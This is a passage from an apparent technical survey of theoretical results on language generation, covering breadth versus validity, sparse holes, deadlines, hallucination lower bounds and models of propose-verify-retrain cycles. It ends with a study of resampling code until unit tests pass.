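3. If an example refutes the candidate in use, it goes back along the chain to the last candidate that still fits, and removes everything further down the list from the scope.

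In the example above, each new candidate now comes into scope only after it has stopped fitting the data. The algorithm therefore keeps using the full set and outputs nearly every integer before the adversary reveals it.

A cleverer adversary can still cause switch losses, but it has to wait longer for each one. The table shows this in the running example, where the full set is both first on the list and the target.

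| Adversary reveals | Candidate in use | Generator outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | Full set | 2, 3 |
| 100 | T(1) | 1,000 |
| 4 (switch loss) | Full set | 5 |
| Only powers of 10, for at least seven steps | Full set | 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and so on |
| Another power of 10 | T(4) | A power of 10 |
| The smallest free number (switch loss) | Full set | The next free number |

The generator used the full set for two steps before the first switch loss and at least eight before the second, and it will use the set for at least 32 before the third. During each of these waits, all its outputs are smaller than the number the adversary takes when the wait ends. The waits at least double from one loss to the next, so the first n numbers can contain at most log₂ n switch losses, or 19 for the first million.

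Any other number that the adversary names first lies inside the candidate in use. The generator always takes the smallest free number there, so its previous output was smaller than the adversary's number. Each number that the adversary gains in this way therefore has a smaller partner that the generator gained first. It follows that the generator's share of the first n numbers is at least

1/2 − (M + log₂ n) ÷ 2n,

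where M is how many numbers the adversary gained before the algorithm settled inside the target. M is finite, so the share tends to at least one half.

### Randomness and extra outputs

The ceiling of one half assumes an adversary that watches the generator and reacts. If the adversary must instead fix the order of its examples in advance, Cai and colleagues show that a generator that makes random choices can guarantee 1 − 1/e, about 63%, on average, and no generator can guarantee more.

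The generator divides the target into blocks and secretly shuffles each one. When the adversary reveals a number from a block, the generator outputs the first number in that block's shuffled order that neither player has named.

The 63% figure comes from a short calculation. In a large block, let s be the fraction that the adversary has revealed and u the fraction that neither player has named. The adversary's next number is free with probability u/(1 − s). As s rises, u falls at a rate of 1 + u/(1 − s), where the 1 comes from the generator's outputs. This gives u = (1 − s)(1 + ln(1 − s)), which reaches zero at s = 1 − 1/e. Until then, the generator gains one number for every number the adversary reveals, so it ends with 63% of the block. An adversary that can react always picks a free number, so u falls at a rate of 2 and reaches zero at s = 1/2.

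A generator that outputs several items per example can guarantee more breadth. With q outputs per example, the guarantees are q/(q + 1) against an adversary that can react and q(1 − e^(−1/q)) against one that can't.

| Outputs per example | Adversary reacts | Adversary fixes the order in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.5% |

The loss of half therefore comes mostly from taking turns. A system that makes many proposals for every result that others publish would lose little this way, though the theorem does not account for the work of testing the proposals.

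People may also disagree about what is important. Cai and colleagues prove that one generator can achieve the same guarantee for any finite number of rankings at once.

### Regions with almost no coverage

An average can hide large gaps. Suppose a generator outputs every positive integer except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It misses only 209 of the first million, and its lower density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* defines a *sparse hole* as a large region that contains many valid items but few of the generator's outputs. *Lower Banach density* detects such holes because it looks at the worst window of each length:

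lim inf (k → ∞) of the smallest value, over all starting points m, of |A ∩ [m, m + k − 1]| ÷ k.

Here A is the set of outputs, and the target's members are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The generator with the growing gaps scores 0. The motivation comes from language models, which represent similar texts as nearby points in a space. A hole in that space could be a topic the model neglects or, in a system that proposes hypotheses, a whole class of mechanisms.

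The guarantee of one half does not extend to lower Banach density. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* constructs a countable list on which every eventually valid generator can end up with a density of zero, even if it produces many items per example.

A later paper by Kleinberg and Wei explains the mechanism through chains of candidates, each inside the one before. The adversary first reveals only members of the narrowest candidate, until the generator outputs only members of that candidate. It then moves to the next wider candidate, and repeats this along the chain. Each move adds a *layer*, the items in the wider candidate but not the narrower one. The adversary always takes the first item in a layer, because the generator has no evidence that the layer is valid until then. After that they take turns, so the generator gets at most half of each layer, rounded down.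 How many items the generator gets in a window of 12 depends on how the layers divide the window.

| Layers in the window | Items the generator can get | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 12 items | 6 | 50% |
| 4 layers of 3 items | 4 | 33% |
| 12 layers of 1 item | 0 | 0% |

Whether an adversary can keep creating windows like the last one depends on the list. A candidate is a *limit* if narrower candidates on the list approximate it more and more closely, as T(1), T(2), T(3), ... approximate the full set. Suppose we keep only the limits, then keep only those that are still limits of the remaining candidates, and repeat. If nothing is left after finitely many rounds, a generator can cover half of every sufficiently long window. In the running example, the first round leaves only the full set and the second leaves nothing, so a generator can avoid sparse holes. For lists in general, Kleinberg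 and Wei give an exact formula for the best local coverage of each target. Every value from 0 to 1/2 occurs for some target, and a single generator achieves the best value for every target on a list.

That last result fails when items vary along two or more dimensions and the regions are rectangles. Kleinberg and Wei construct a list with one special target. One valid generator guarantees local coverage of 1/4 for the special target, and another guarantees 1/2 for every other target. But if a single generator guarantees x for the special target and y for all the others, then x + y is at most 1/2. A generator that guarantees 1/2 for the others therefore guarantees nothing for the special target, so a designer would have to decide in advance which possible truths matter more. Roughly speaking, within each small square of four points, one output helps to cover wide rectangles and another helps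 to cover tall ones, and the generator must produce one of them before the examples show which is needed.

Geometry can cause holes in coverage even when the target is known. For some targets in two or more dimensions, an adversary can force a local coverage of zero by exploiting huge rectangles that contain few valid items. Ignoring such rectangles removes this problem, but not the conflict between targets.

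### Deadlines

Lower density also gives full credit for an important item that the generator outputs extremely late. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for the item ranked i only if the generator outputs it by step D(i), where D is a deadline function. The *timely* lower density is the lowest level to which the share of items output on time keeps returning.

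On some lists, including the running example, an adversary can force a generator that eventually stops making errors to have a timely lower density of zero, whatever the deadlines. Suppose the target is the full set and item i is due by step i². The adversary behaves as if the target were T(7) for 10^12 steps, by which point the first million numbers are due. Only 13 of them belong to T(7). The generator must eventually stop outputting numbers outside T(7), since T(7) might be the target. If it outputs 1,000 such numbers before stopping, it has delivered at most 1,013 of the million on time, or about 0.1%. The adversary then reveals 8 and repeats the process with T(8), waiting long enough to push the share lower still. The generator can output the missing numbers after their deadlines, which is how it reaches an ordinary density of one half, but they don't count toward its timely density.

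The same reasoning gives the result that Ganju and colleagues call the *hallucination barrier*. Let D⁻¹(t) be roughly the number of items due by step t. To deliver a fixed share of them, the generator must output a number of items proportional to D⁻¹(t). Nearly all of these would be errors if the target were the thin set. So if a generator's error rate up to step t shrinks faster than D⁻¹(t)/t on every target, its timely lower density is zero on some list. The full proof covers randomised generators. The adversary makes each stage long enough that the chance of many lucky guesses shrinks exponentially from stage to stage, so almost surely the generator makes many lucky guesses in only finitely many stages.

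With deadlines of i², D⁻¹(t)/t is 1/√t, so by step 10^12 the barrier is on the order of one error per million outputs. With deadlines of 10i, the barrier stays at one error per ten outputs. An error rate that tends to zero is therefore not enough when deadlines grow only in proportion to rank.

When deadlines grow faster than that, Ganju and colleagues show that an error rate tending to zero is enough for a timely density of one half. Their algorithm mostly follows a valid generator that already has an ordinary density of one half. At random steps it speculates instead:

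1. It keeps a shortlist of the first C candidates, where C slowly increases.
2. It picks one of them at random and outputs that candidate's highest-ranked item that neither player has named.
3. Between one deadline and the next, it does this about 10 × C times.

Once the true target is on the shortlist, about ten of these guesses come from it between consecutive deadlines. That is enough for the generator or the adversary to have produced each of the target's first i items by the i-th deadline. The gaps between deadlines grow faster than C, so speculation makes up a shrinking share of the outputs.

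Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination is necessary for timely breadth. Their proof supports this for errors that are systematic guesses drawn from a hypothesis that may be true. It gives no reason to think that careless mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or an invented citation, add breadth.

The impossibility result also depends on measuring the share by the lowest level it keeps returning to. Ganju and colleagues show that a generator that eventually stops making errors can reach a timely share of one half infinitely often, even if item i is due at step i, though the share can fall close to zero in between.

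### When more errors help and when they don't

Without deadlines, letting a generator make errors forever does not increase the density it can reach for countable collections, since it can already reach the maximum of one half with finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) therefore studies uncountable collections, which are too large to arrange in a numbered list. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers.

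One of their collections forces the generator to make infinitely many errors, although the error rate falls to zero. It uses a tree where every node has two branches and a node at depth d holds a pool of d items. The target consists of all the pools along one infinite path. Once the adversary reveals an item from a pool, the generator can safely output the rest of that pool. When the pool runs out, the generator has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary takes the other one. With pools of 1, 2, 3 and so on, this forces 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps (2%) and 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%).

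Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for any error rate above zero, up to and including 100%, some collection allows generation at that rate but no lower. They also prove that for any such error rate and any density up to one half, some collection allows exactly that pair. For that collection, a generator cannot improve either value by accepting a worse one for the other.

Their simplest example of errors that do not increase breadth is the collection of all sets that contain the powers of 2. A generator can output powers of 2 and never be wrong, but its density may be zero. If it tries any other number, the adversary can leave that number out of the target. The target can include any combination of the other numbers, so an example gives no evidence about whether another number is valid. Guessing can increase breadth only if the candidate sets have some structure that links one item to another.

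It remains an open question whether, without deadlines, there is any collection on which a higher error rate allows a higher density.

### How far the theory applies to real systems

These theorems assume unlimited computation. The limits they set therefore also apply to practical systems that meet the other assumptions, but those systems may not be able to achieve the guarantee of one half. The patient-scope algorithm, for example, relies on the same comparisons between infinite sets as the original. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* leaves computational and statistical efficiency to future work, and Panigrahi and colleagues call for a complexity theory of generation.

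The guarantees also hold only in the limit. In the formula for the patient-scope algorithm, no one can put an upper bound on M in advance. If M is a million, the guarantee does not cover the first million items, and a laboratory may never consider more than that. Ganju and colleagues account for time by adding deadlines, but their guarantee also begins only after an unknown number of steps.

The worst-case order of examples is harder to assess. No adversary arranges the scientific record to defeat a particular model, and the rise from 50% to 63% shows that part of the loss comes from an adversary that reacts to the model. But the hallucination barrier requires only an order that stays within a narrow set for long periods. A research field that studies one family of materials for decades would produce a similar order. It is unknown how much breadth a valid generator could achieve on a typical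 order of examples. Kleinberg and Wei leave open whether sparse holes of the kind they study explain the gaps observed in language models' outputs.

Finally, the theory treats validity as all or nothing. A near miss counts the same as nonsense, and a generator that keeps repeating even one error is not "eventually valid". Language models do not stop making errors, so the theorems about eventually valid generators neither imply that such models must collapse nor guarantee them half of the target. Results that allow a continuing error rate and statistical bounds on error for models trained on random examples are closer to practice.

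The counting argument behind the hallucination barrier still holds when all four assumptions are relaxed. Suppose the data fit two hypotheses about 1,000 untested compounds. The broad one implies that all of them are stable, and the narrow one implies that only 50 are. If a model proposes 475 of the 950 compounds on which the hypotheses disagree, it covers half of those compounds if the broad hypothesis is right and makes 475 errors if the narrow one is right. More computing power cannot change this, and the argument requires neither an adversary nor an infinite run. If some errors are more severe than others, the trade-off remains, but the errors are weighted differently.

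The better choice depends on how likely each hypothesis is and how serious an error is. Testing a few of the disputed compounds first may show which hypothesis is correct before the model has made most of the 475 errors.

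## Why new statements carry errors when nothing checks them

The theorems so far concern a generator that receives examples forever, usually in the worst possible order. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied a situation closer to ordinary training: how often a model makes false statements after it has been trained on a fixed number of random examples. That rate depends on how much the training data leave out.

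### Estimating what the training data leave out

In this framework, a source produces documents, each stating at most one fact. Each statement has an unknown probability of appearing in the next document. Statements with a probability above zero are *facts*, and all others are hallucinations. The training data are n documents drawn independently from the source, and none contains a falsehood.

For example, a million compounds and 10,000 proteins give 10 billion statements of the form "compound A inhibits protein B". Suppose 100,000 of them are true.

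Kalai and Vempala make two main assumptions. The first, *sparse truth*, is that false statements far outnumber true ones, here by about 100,000 to 1. The second, *regularity*, is that given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing in the next document. Under regularity, the data give no reason to prefer one unreported compound-protein pair to another.

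The *missing mass* is the probability that the next document states a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing method estimates it as the share of training documents whose fact occurs exactly once. Suppose 20 of 100 training documents state such a fact. A document picked at random from the 100 then has a 20% chance of stating a fact that appears in none of the other 99. The next document from the source has roughly the same chance of stating a fact that appears in none of the 100.

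We can group statements by the probability a model gives them. The model is *calibrated* if its total probability for each group equals the source's total. *Miscalibration* measures the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model must put roughly 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Regularity prevents it from concentrating that 20% on the true ones, and because true statements are sparse, nearly all unseen statements are false. Roughly a fifth of the model's statements are therefore false, even though its training data contained no errors.

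### The bound

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≥ share of documents whose fact occurs once − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ n),

where false statements outnumber true ones by at least e^s to 1. The last two terms allow for luck. With 100 documents and 99% confidence, the square-root term alone is 0.62, so the theorem guarantees nothing and "a fifth" is only an estimate. If 20,000 of 100,000 documents state a fact that occurs once, the two allowances in the inhibitor example come to 0.3% and 2.0%. A perfectly calibrated model then errs on at least 17.7% of its statements.

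The lower bound on the error rate cannot be much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that repeats a random training fact 80% of the time and outputs a random unseen statement the other 20%. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and errs at most 20% of the time.

A model that only repeats training facts makes no errors. But it assigns no probability to the unseen facts that make up 20% of the source, so its miscalibration is at least 20% and the lower bound on its error rate falls to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training similarly trades calibration for fewer errors. They cite GPT-4, whose confidence on a multiple-choice exam was less well calibrated after post-training.

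In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that choose each item in a film record from the previous item alone. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the error rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. When they fine-tuned language models on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced errors by up to 40% without lowering accuracy on known facts. Repetition concentrates probability on well-learned facts, so part of the gain probably comes from the models making fewer new statements.

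### Innovation and hallucination

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They defined a model's *innovation rate* as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Every hallucination is an innovation, because the training data contain no falsehoods. They proved that if true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, almost every innovation is also a hallucination, whether or not the model is calibrated.

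The core of the proof is a bound on q, the chance that any given unseen statement is true. The expected number of unseen truths is q times the number of unseen statements, and it cannot exceed the total number of truths. In the inhibitor example, q is therefore at most about 1 in 100,000, and a model cannot beat those odds by choosing which unseen statements to make. A model with an innovation rate of 20% errs on at least 19.9998% of its statements on average, and on at least 19.98% with 99% confidence.

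More training data does not improve these odds. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, which drops the assumption about expected probabilities of appearing, weakens as n grows, so it left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on n. More data can still reduce errors indirectly, because it shrinks the missing mass, which lets a calibrated model produce new statements less often. But each fact added to the training data leaves one fewer truth among the unseen statements, so a new statement becomes slightly less likely to be true.

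Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. However, the judges only decided whether each text could be a review. The result is weak evidence about models that can reason about an untested claim.

### Judging statements and rewarding guesses

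Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". They also linked generating to judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the source and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − miscalibration at the threshold.

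Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source. Valid statements are half the test, so this is a judging error of 10%. If the model is calibrated, it gives 20% of its probability to the statements it rates below the threshold. The few valid statements in that group receive very little of it, so nearly all of the 20% goes to errors.

The result applies to any cause of misjudgment, not just missing facts. For instance, models miscount letters partly because they process text as tokens. Errors are rare where a learnable pattern separates valid from invalid statements, as in spelling.

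Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that appeared in *Nature*, tested a remedy on four models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but correct answers also fell from 49% to 42%, so the remedy would lower its score on a benchmark that measures only accuracy. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, a version of the remedy raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

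### When some unseen statements are more likely than others

The bounds on new statements depend mainly on regularity, which rarely holds in science. Among 10 billion pairs, a chemist would find some more promising than others. If a compound inhibits a protein, its close chemical relatives may do so too, and simulations of how molecules fit together can identify other candidates.

The regularity assumption resembles one that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses in connection with Hume's problem of induction. If every possible rule linking inputs to outputs is equally likely at the start, observing some outputs gives no information about the rest. Regularity likewise rules out learning which unseen statements are true.

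Kalai and Vempala recognise this limit. They exclude *systematic* statements such as 17 < 252,395, which follow from a rule. They also note that a model may make fewer errors about who ate what for lunch if many people eat predictably. In a relaxed version of their theorem, the most likely unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. In the inhibitor example, the 99% guarantee disappears once r reaches about 60.

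Das and Srivastava's bound remains informative for much larger r. At r = 60, a new statement has at most a 0.06% chance of being true. But if chemical similarity makes statements about some pairs 50% likely to be true, r is 50,000, and a model that proposes only those pairs is wrong in half of its new statements.

The proof shows, without assuming regularity, that the expected valid share of a model's new statements equals their average probability of being true, weighted by how often the model makes each one. Regularity makes this average the same for every model. Without it, a model that can identify which statements are more likely to be true has a higher valid share than one that cannot.

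Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) also found in *No Free Lunch* that low error rates require prior information about the facts. They studied a learner that must choose between two given models. However much truthful data the learner has, there is a case in which one model almost never errs, the other always errs, and the learner picks the one that always errs more than a third of the time.

A learner that can build its own model does better if the set of facts belongs to a known family with finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the family is. Suppose theory implies that the compounds in some series are stable up to an unknown size. If the data include a stable compound with 40 atoms, the learner can safely propose every smaller compound in the series, including those nobody has made.

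However, a model that learns rules still needs memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can err on arbitrary facts even after seeing all of them. It builds on *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), which treats factual recall as a problem of limited storage. If a model retains 10 bits of information per fact and accepts every true statement, it also accepts at least 1 in 1,024 false ones. If there are 100,000 false statements for each true one, that rate means accepting about 98 false statements for each true one. Learning rules helps a model infer unseen facts, but the rules take up the same limited storage. Looking up known facts in a database would ease this constraint.

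### A frontier of plausible statements

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) revised the framework to let unseen statements have unequal chances of being true. They point out that the original assumptions make discovery essentially impossible for any learning method. They add a *frontier* of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the data, and keep regularity for the remaining unseen statements. On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If the probabilities range from 10% to 50%, a model makes between one and nine errors per discovery on average.

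The missing mass, M, then limits how many discoveries a model makes. For a calibrated model, and under a further technical condition, the expected share of its statements that are discoveries lies roughly between α(1 − ρ)M and βM, where ρ is the share of its new statements that fall outside the frontier. With M = 20%, ρ = 25% and the same α and β, the expected share is roughly between 1.5% and 10%. Facts that occur once in the training data therefore indicate room for discovery as well as a risk of errors.

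To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, on materials data. They varied the share of training examples whose chemical system (set of elements) occurred only once. They then asked the models to name materials from their elements, desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that hid the composition. These materials first appeared in a public database after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on a larger share of one-off systems recovered more of them. A similar experiment on edits to DNA sequences showed the same pattern. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, the models made more errors as well as more discoveries as the share increased.

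Training for three or five passes over the data worsened calibration and removed the trend, as the theory predicts. Another check held the number of chemical systems at 5,000 among 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the share of one-off systems. But that design also changed how evenly the examples were spread across systems. With no one-off systems, each system had two examples. At the highest share, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. The experiment therefore rules out the number of systems as the explanation, but not the uneven spread.

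The scoring accepted only exact matches, so a different material that met the requirements counted as an error. The models also received far more guidance than a scientist looking for an unknown material would have.

### What the bounds mean for discovery

Missing mass measures what the source has yet to report, not what remains undiscovered. If most papers cover the same well-studied inhibitors, the missing mass may be low even though thousands of others remain undiscovered. In the basic framework, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source would never report it, though Kalai and Vempala note that their results also hold if truth is defined separately.

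A model with a high error rate can still be useful for discovery. If a confirmed discovery is worth $10,000, as in the comparison of systems A and B, testing a candidate is worthwhile whenever the test costs less than $10,000 times the chance that the candidate is true.

| Chance that a candidate is true | Expected errors per discovery | Break-even cost of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (inhibitors under regularity) | 99,999 | $0.10 |
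| 1% | 99 | $100 |
| 10% | 9 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 1 | $5,000 |
| 90% | 0.11 | $9,000 |

Penalties for wrong answers need to reflect these costs. Under a rule that Kalai and colleagues tested, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A system that applied this threshold to hypotheses would withhold one with a 10% chance of being true, even if testing it for $100 would yield $900 on average. It could instead present the hypothesis as a guess and state the odds.

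The bounds on new statements also assume that the model learns only from its training data. Testing an unseen statement provides more evidence about it, and Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback may let models innovate with less hallucination. But if few of the new statements are true, even a verifier with a low false-positive rate can accept more false statements than true ones.

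## Models of the cycle of proposing, checking and retraining

A system that tests its own proposals gets information that valid examples alone cannot provide. How much this helps depends on how often the test is wrong and what the system does with the results. Avestimehr and colleagues built the NOVA model to study both factors over many rounds.

### One round of the cycle

In each round, the model draws candidates independently from its current distribution. The verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability r and an invalid one with probability δ, the false-positive rate. Accepted candidates go into an archive, and retraining on the archive changes the model's distribution for the next round.

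At any point, the model's next proposal has probability M of being valid and not yet in the archive, A of being valid but already in the archive, and U of being invalid, so M + A + U = 1. Suppose a materials model has M = 1%, A = 9% and U = 90%, and the verifier accepts 90% of valid candidates. Then 10,000 proposals yield about 90 discoveries, as long as few of them repeat each other.

The rate of progress is determined by M, the probability that the model's next output is a valid item not yet found. Each discovery reduces M unless retraining moves probability towards items not yet found. The Good–Turing method cannot estimate M from a batch of outputs, because it also counts invalid items and items found in earlier rounds.

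### Four conditions for finding everything

Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the system eventually finds every valid item, with probability 1, if there are finitely many of them, the archive starts without errors, and four conditions hold.

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The archive never loses a valid item | Forgetting |
| Every undiscovered valid item keeps getting enough chances to appear | Exploration failure: the model stops proposing parts of the valid set |
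| The verifier's chance of accepting each valid item stays above some fixed level | Acceptance failure: the model proposes valid items but the verifier keeps rejecting them |
| The verifier never accepts an invalid item | Contamination |

An item has "enough chances" if its chances of appearing in each round add up to infinity over all rounds. A 1% chance in every round is enough. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each round, the total is only 2%, so the item will probably never appear.

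Reliable feedback, like correctly labelled examples, makes full breadth possible, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. If there are infinitely many valid items, the system eventually finds each one but never has all of them.

### Lock-in and anchoring

Retraining can violate the second condition even if every valid item starts with a good chance. Avestimehr and colleagues show this with a simple retraining rule:

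new probability ∝ (current probability)^ρ × (base probability)^(1−ρ) × e^(γ × score).

In the simplest version, the score is 1 for items in the archive and 0 for all others. The base distribution never changes and could come from the original pretrained model or from continued training on the original data. If η is the strength of the reward and λ the strength of the anchor to the base distribution, then ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ).

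Without an anchor (λ = 0), each round multiplies the odds of an archived item over an undiscovered one by e^η. Suppose there are only two items, X and Y, both valid and equally likely at first, and the model makes one proposal per round. It proposes X first, the verifier accepts it, and each retraining then doubles the odds of X over Y (e^η = 2). While Y remains undiscovered, the chance of proposing it is 1/3 in the next round, then 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on. Multiplying the chances of missing Y in each round gives a 42% probability that the model never finds it. This failure is called *lock-in*, and it can happen even when the verifier makes no errors.

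An anchor limits the advantage that X can build up. With λ = 1, the odds of X over Y never exceed 2 to 1, so the chance that Y is still missing after ten more rounds is below 2%. With λ = 0.1, the odds can rise to 1,024 to 1. The model still finds Y eventually, but may take about a thousand proposals.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar effect in a mathematical model of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. If the verifier is better than chance, the probability of wrong answers falls towards zero, so validity rises towards 100%. Breadth shrinks to a single answer, because the correct answer that was most likely at the start displaces the other correct ones.

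Anchoring keeps items reachable but adds no new ones, because the rule multiplies probabilities and an item with a base probability of zero stays at zero. Language models give almost every string some probability, but an item with a base probability of one in a trillion may still take about a trillion proposals to find.

New items can become reachable if the system mutates or combines existing ones, or if a person guides it. Avestimehr and colleagues treat the human contribution as the product of three factors. If an expert's hints raise M tenfold, expert review raises the share of valid items accepted from 60% to 90%, and the expert's own proposals increase discoveries by a third, the total gain is 10 × 1.5 × 1.33, or about twentyfold.

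### The contamination threshold

When the verifier sometimes accepts invalid items, each proposal has a probability rM of adding a new valid item to the archive and a probability δU of adding an invalid one. If repeats within a batch are rare, the invalid share of what the system newly accepts is

f = δU ÷ (rM + δU).

To keep this share at or below a chosen limit f, the false-positive rate must not exceed

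δ* = rMf ÷ (U(1 − f)).

With r = 0.9, U = 0.9 and a limit of 10%, δ* is M/9. The table compares an early stage, when 1% of proposals are valid and new, with a later one, when 0.01% are.

| | M = 0.01 | M = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false-positive rate that meets the 10% limit | 0.11% | 0.0011% |
| New valid items accepted per million proposals, at a fixed 1% rate | 9,000 | 90 |
| Invalid items accepted per million proposals, at a fixed 1% rate | 9,000 | 9,000 |
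| Invalid share of newly accepted items | 50% | 99% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns, but the archive gets worse because discoveries have become rarer while errors have not. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the *contamination trap*. A system can escape it if U falls along with M, for example because the generator mostly repeats known items instead of making errors. With M = 0.0001 and U = 0.009, the invalid share returns to 50%.

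Checking again also helps if the errors are independent. In the later stage, requiring proposals to pass two independent checks lowers the invalid share from 99% to 53%, and requiring three lowers it to about 1%. Repeating the check doesn't help if every check misses the same flaw.

### The rising cost of discoveries

Even with a perfect verifier, new discoveries take more and more proposals, because the system finds the most likely items first and then keeps proposing them. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that, among accepted valid proposals, the jth most common item appears with a frequency proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. After E such proposals, the system has probably found roughly the E^(1/α) most common items, since each of these is expected to appear at least once. Finding D distinct items therefore takes a number of proposals proportional to D^α.

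With α = 2, making ten times as many discoveries takes a hundred times as much generation: 10,000 accepted valid proposals contain about 138 distinct items, and a million contain about 1,380. With α = 1.2, it takes about 16 times as much. The generation needed for each further discovery grows as D^(α−1), where D is the number of discoveries, so with α = 2 the thousandth takes about ten times as much as the hundredth.

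More computing power only partly offsets this. If computing power doubles every year and α is 2, the system's total discoveries can double only every two years.

The law applies only while the valid share of proposals and the acceptance rate stay above fixed levels, and while most of the valid set remains undiscovered. Avestimehr and colleagues suggest illustrative values of α, from 2 for elementary mathematics down to 1.05 for open problems, but did not measure them. The law excludes the resources needed for checking.

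### When widening the search pays

In an appendix on the resources needed for verification, Avestimehr and colleagues assume that the system checks every proposal. They note that if it checks only some, no general rule gives the best split between generating and checking, because the best split depends on how well the system ranks its proposals.

One simple case does have an exact answer. Suppose the system recognizes repeats of known items at no cost and checks everything else, and the verifier accepts every valid item. If a proposal costs g and a check costs k, the average cost per discovery is

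g/M + k(1 + U/M).

A wider search usually increases M, which saves proposals, but it may also increase U/M, the number of invalid items per new valid one, which adds checks. Here is a made-up example:

| | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of known items (A) | 95% | 40% |
| New valid items (M) | 1% | 3% |
| Invalid items (U) | 4% | 57% |
| Proposals per discovery | 100 | 33 |
| Checks per discovery | 5 | 20 |

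For each discovery, widening the search saves 67 proposals and adds 15 checks. This lowers the cost of a discovery if a check costs less than about 4.4 times as much as a proposal. Suppose a proposal costs $0.10. If each check is a $0.01 software test, a discovery costs about $10 in the narrow search and $3.50 in the wide one. If each check is a $2,000 experiment, a discovery costs about $10,000 in the narrow search and $40,000 in the wide one.

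The comparison changes as the narrow search runs out of new items. If M for the narrow search falls to 0.2% while U stays at 4%, that search needs 500 proposals and 21 checks per discovery. The wide search is then cheaper whatever a check costs, provided it still performs as it did at the start. A laboratory with expensive experiments therefore has reason to start with a narrow search and widen it later.

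False positives make widening the search less attractive. With a false-positive rate of 1%, invalid items make up about 4% of accepted items in the narrow search and 16% in the wide search.

More careful checks would reduce that share but take more effort. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a verifier whose false-positive rate δ is proportional to 1/w^a, where w is the effort per check. If M falls by a factor of 100, δ must also fall by a factor of 100 to keep the invalid share the same, and each discovery requires about 100 times as many checks. If a = 1, each check also takes 100 times the effort, so the total checking effort per discovery rises about 10,000-fold. If a = 2, each check takes 10 times the effort, and the total rises about 1,000-fold.

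The paper's formula minimizes the cost per discovery, including a penalty for false positives, when generation is the larger expense. With a = 1, it increases the effort per check only tenfold, so the number of invalid items per discovery also rises tenfold.

### Resampling until a flawed test passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested a simpler loop without retraining, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. For two sets of basic programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, it used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were correct. In one false positive, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

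Unlimited attempts cannot raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. For several weaker models, this ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a correct program earns one point and a false positive loses some number of points. With a loss of four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation deducted nothing for computing. When the loss was large enough, the best number was zero.

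Later attempts are worse, even though the model does not change between them, because tasks vary in difficulty. Most easy tasks pass within an attempt or two, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, on which the model's programs are more often wrong.

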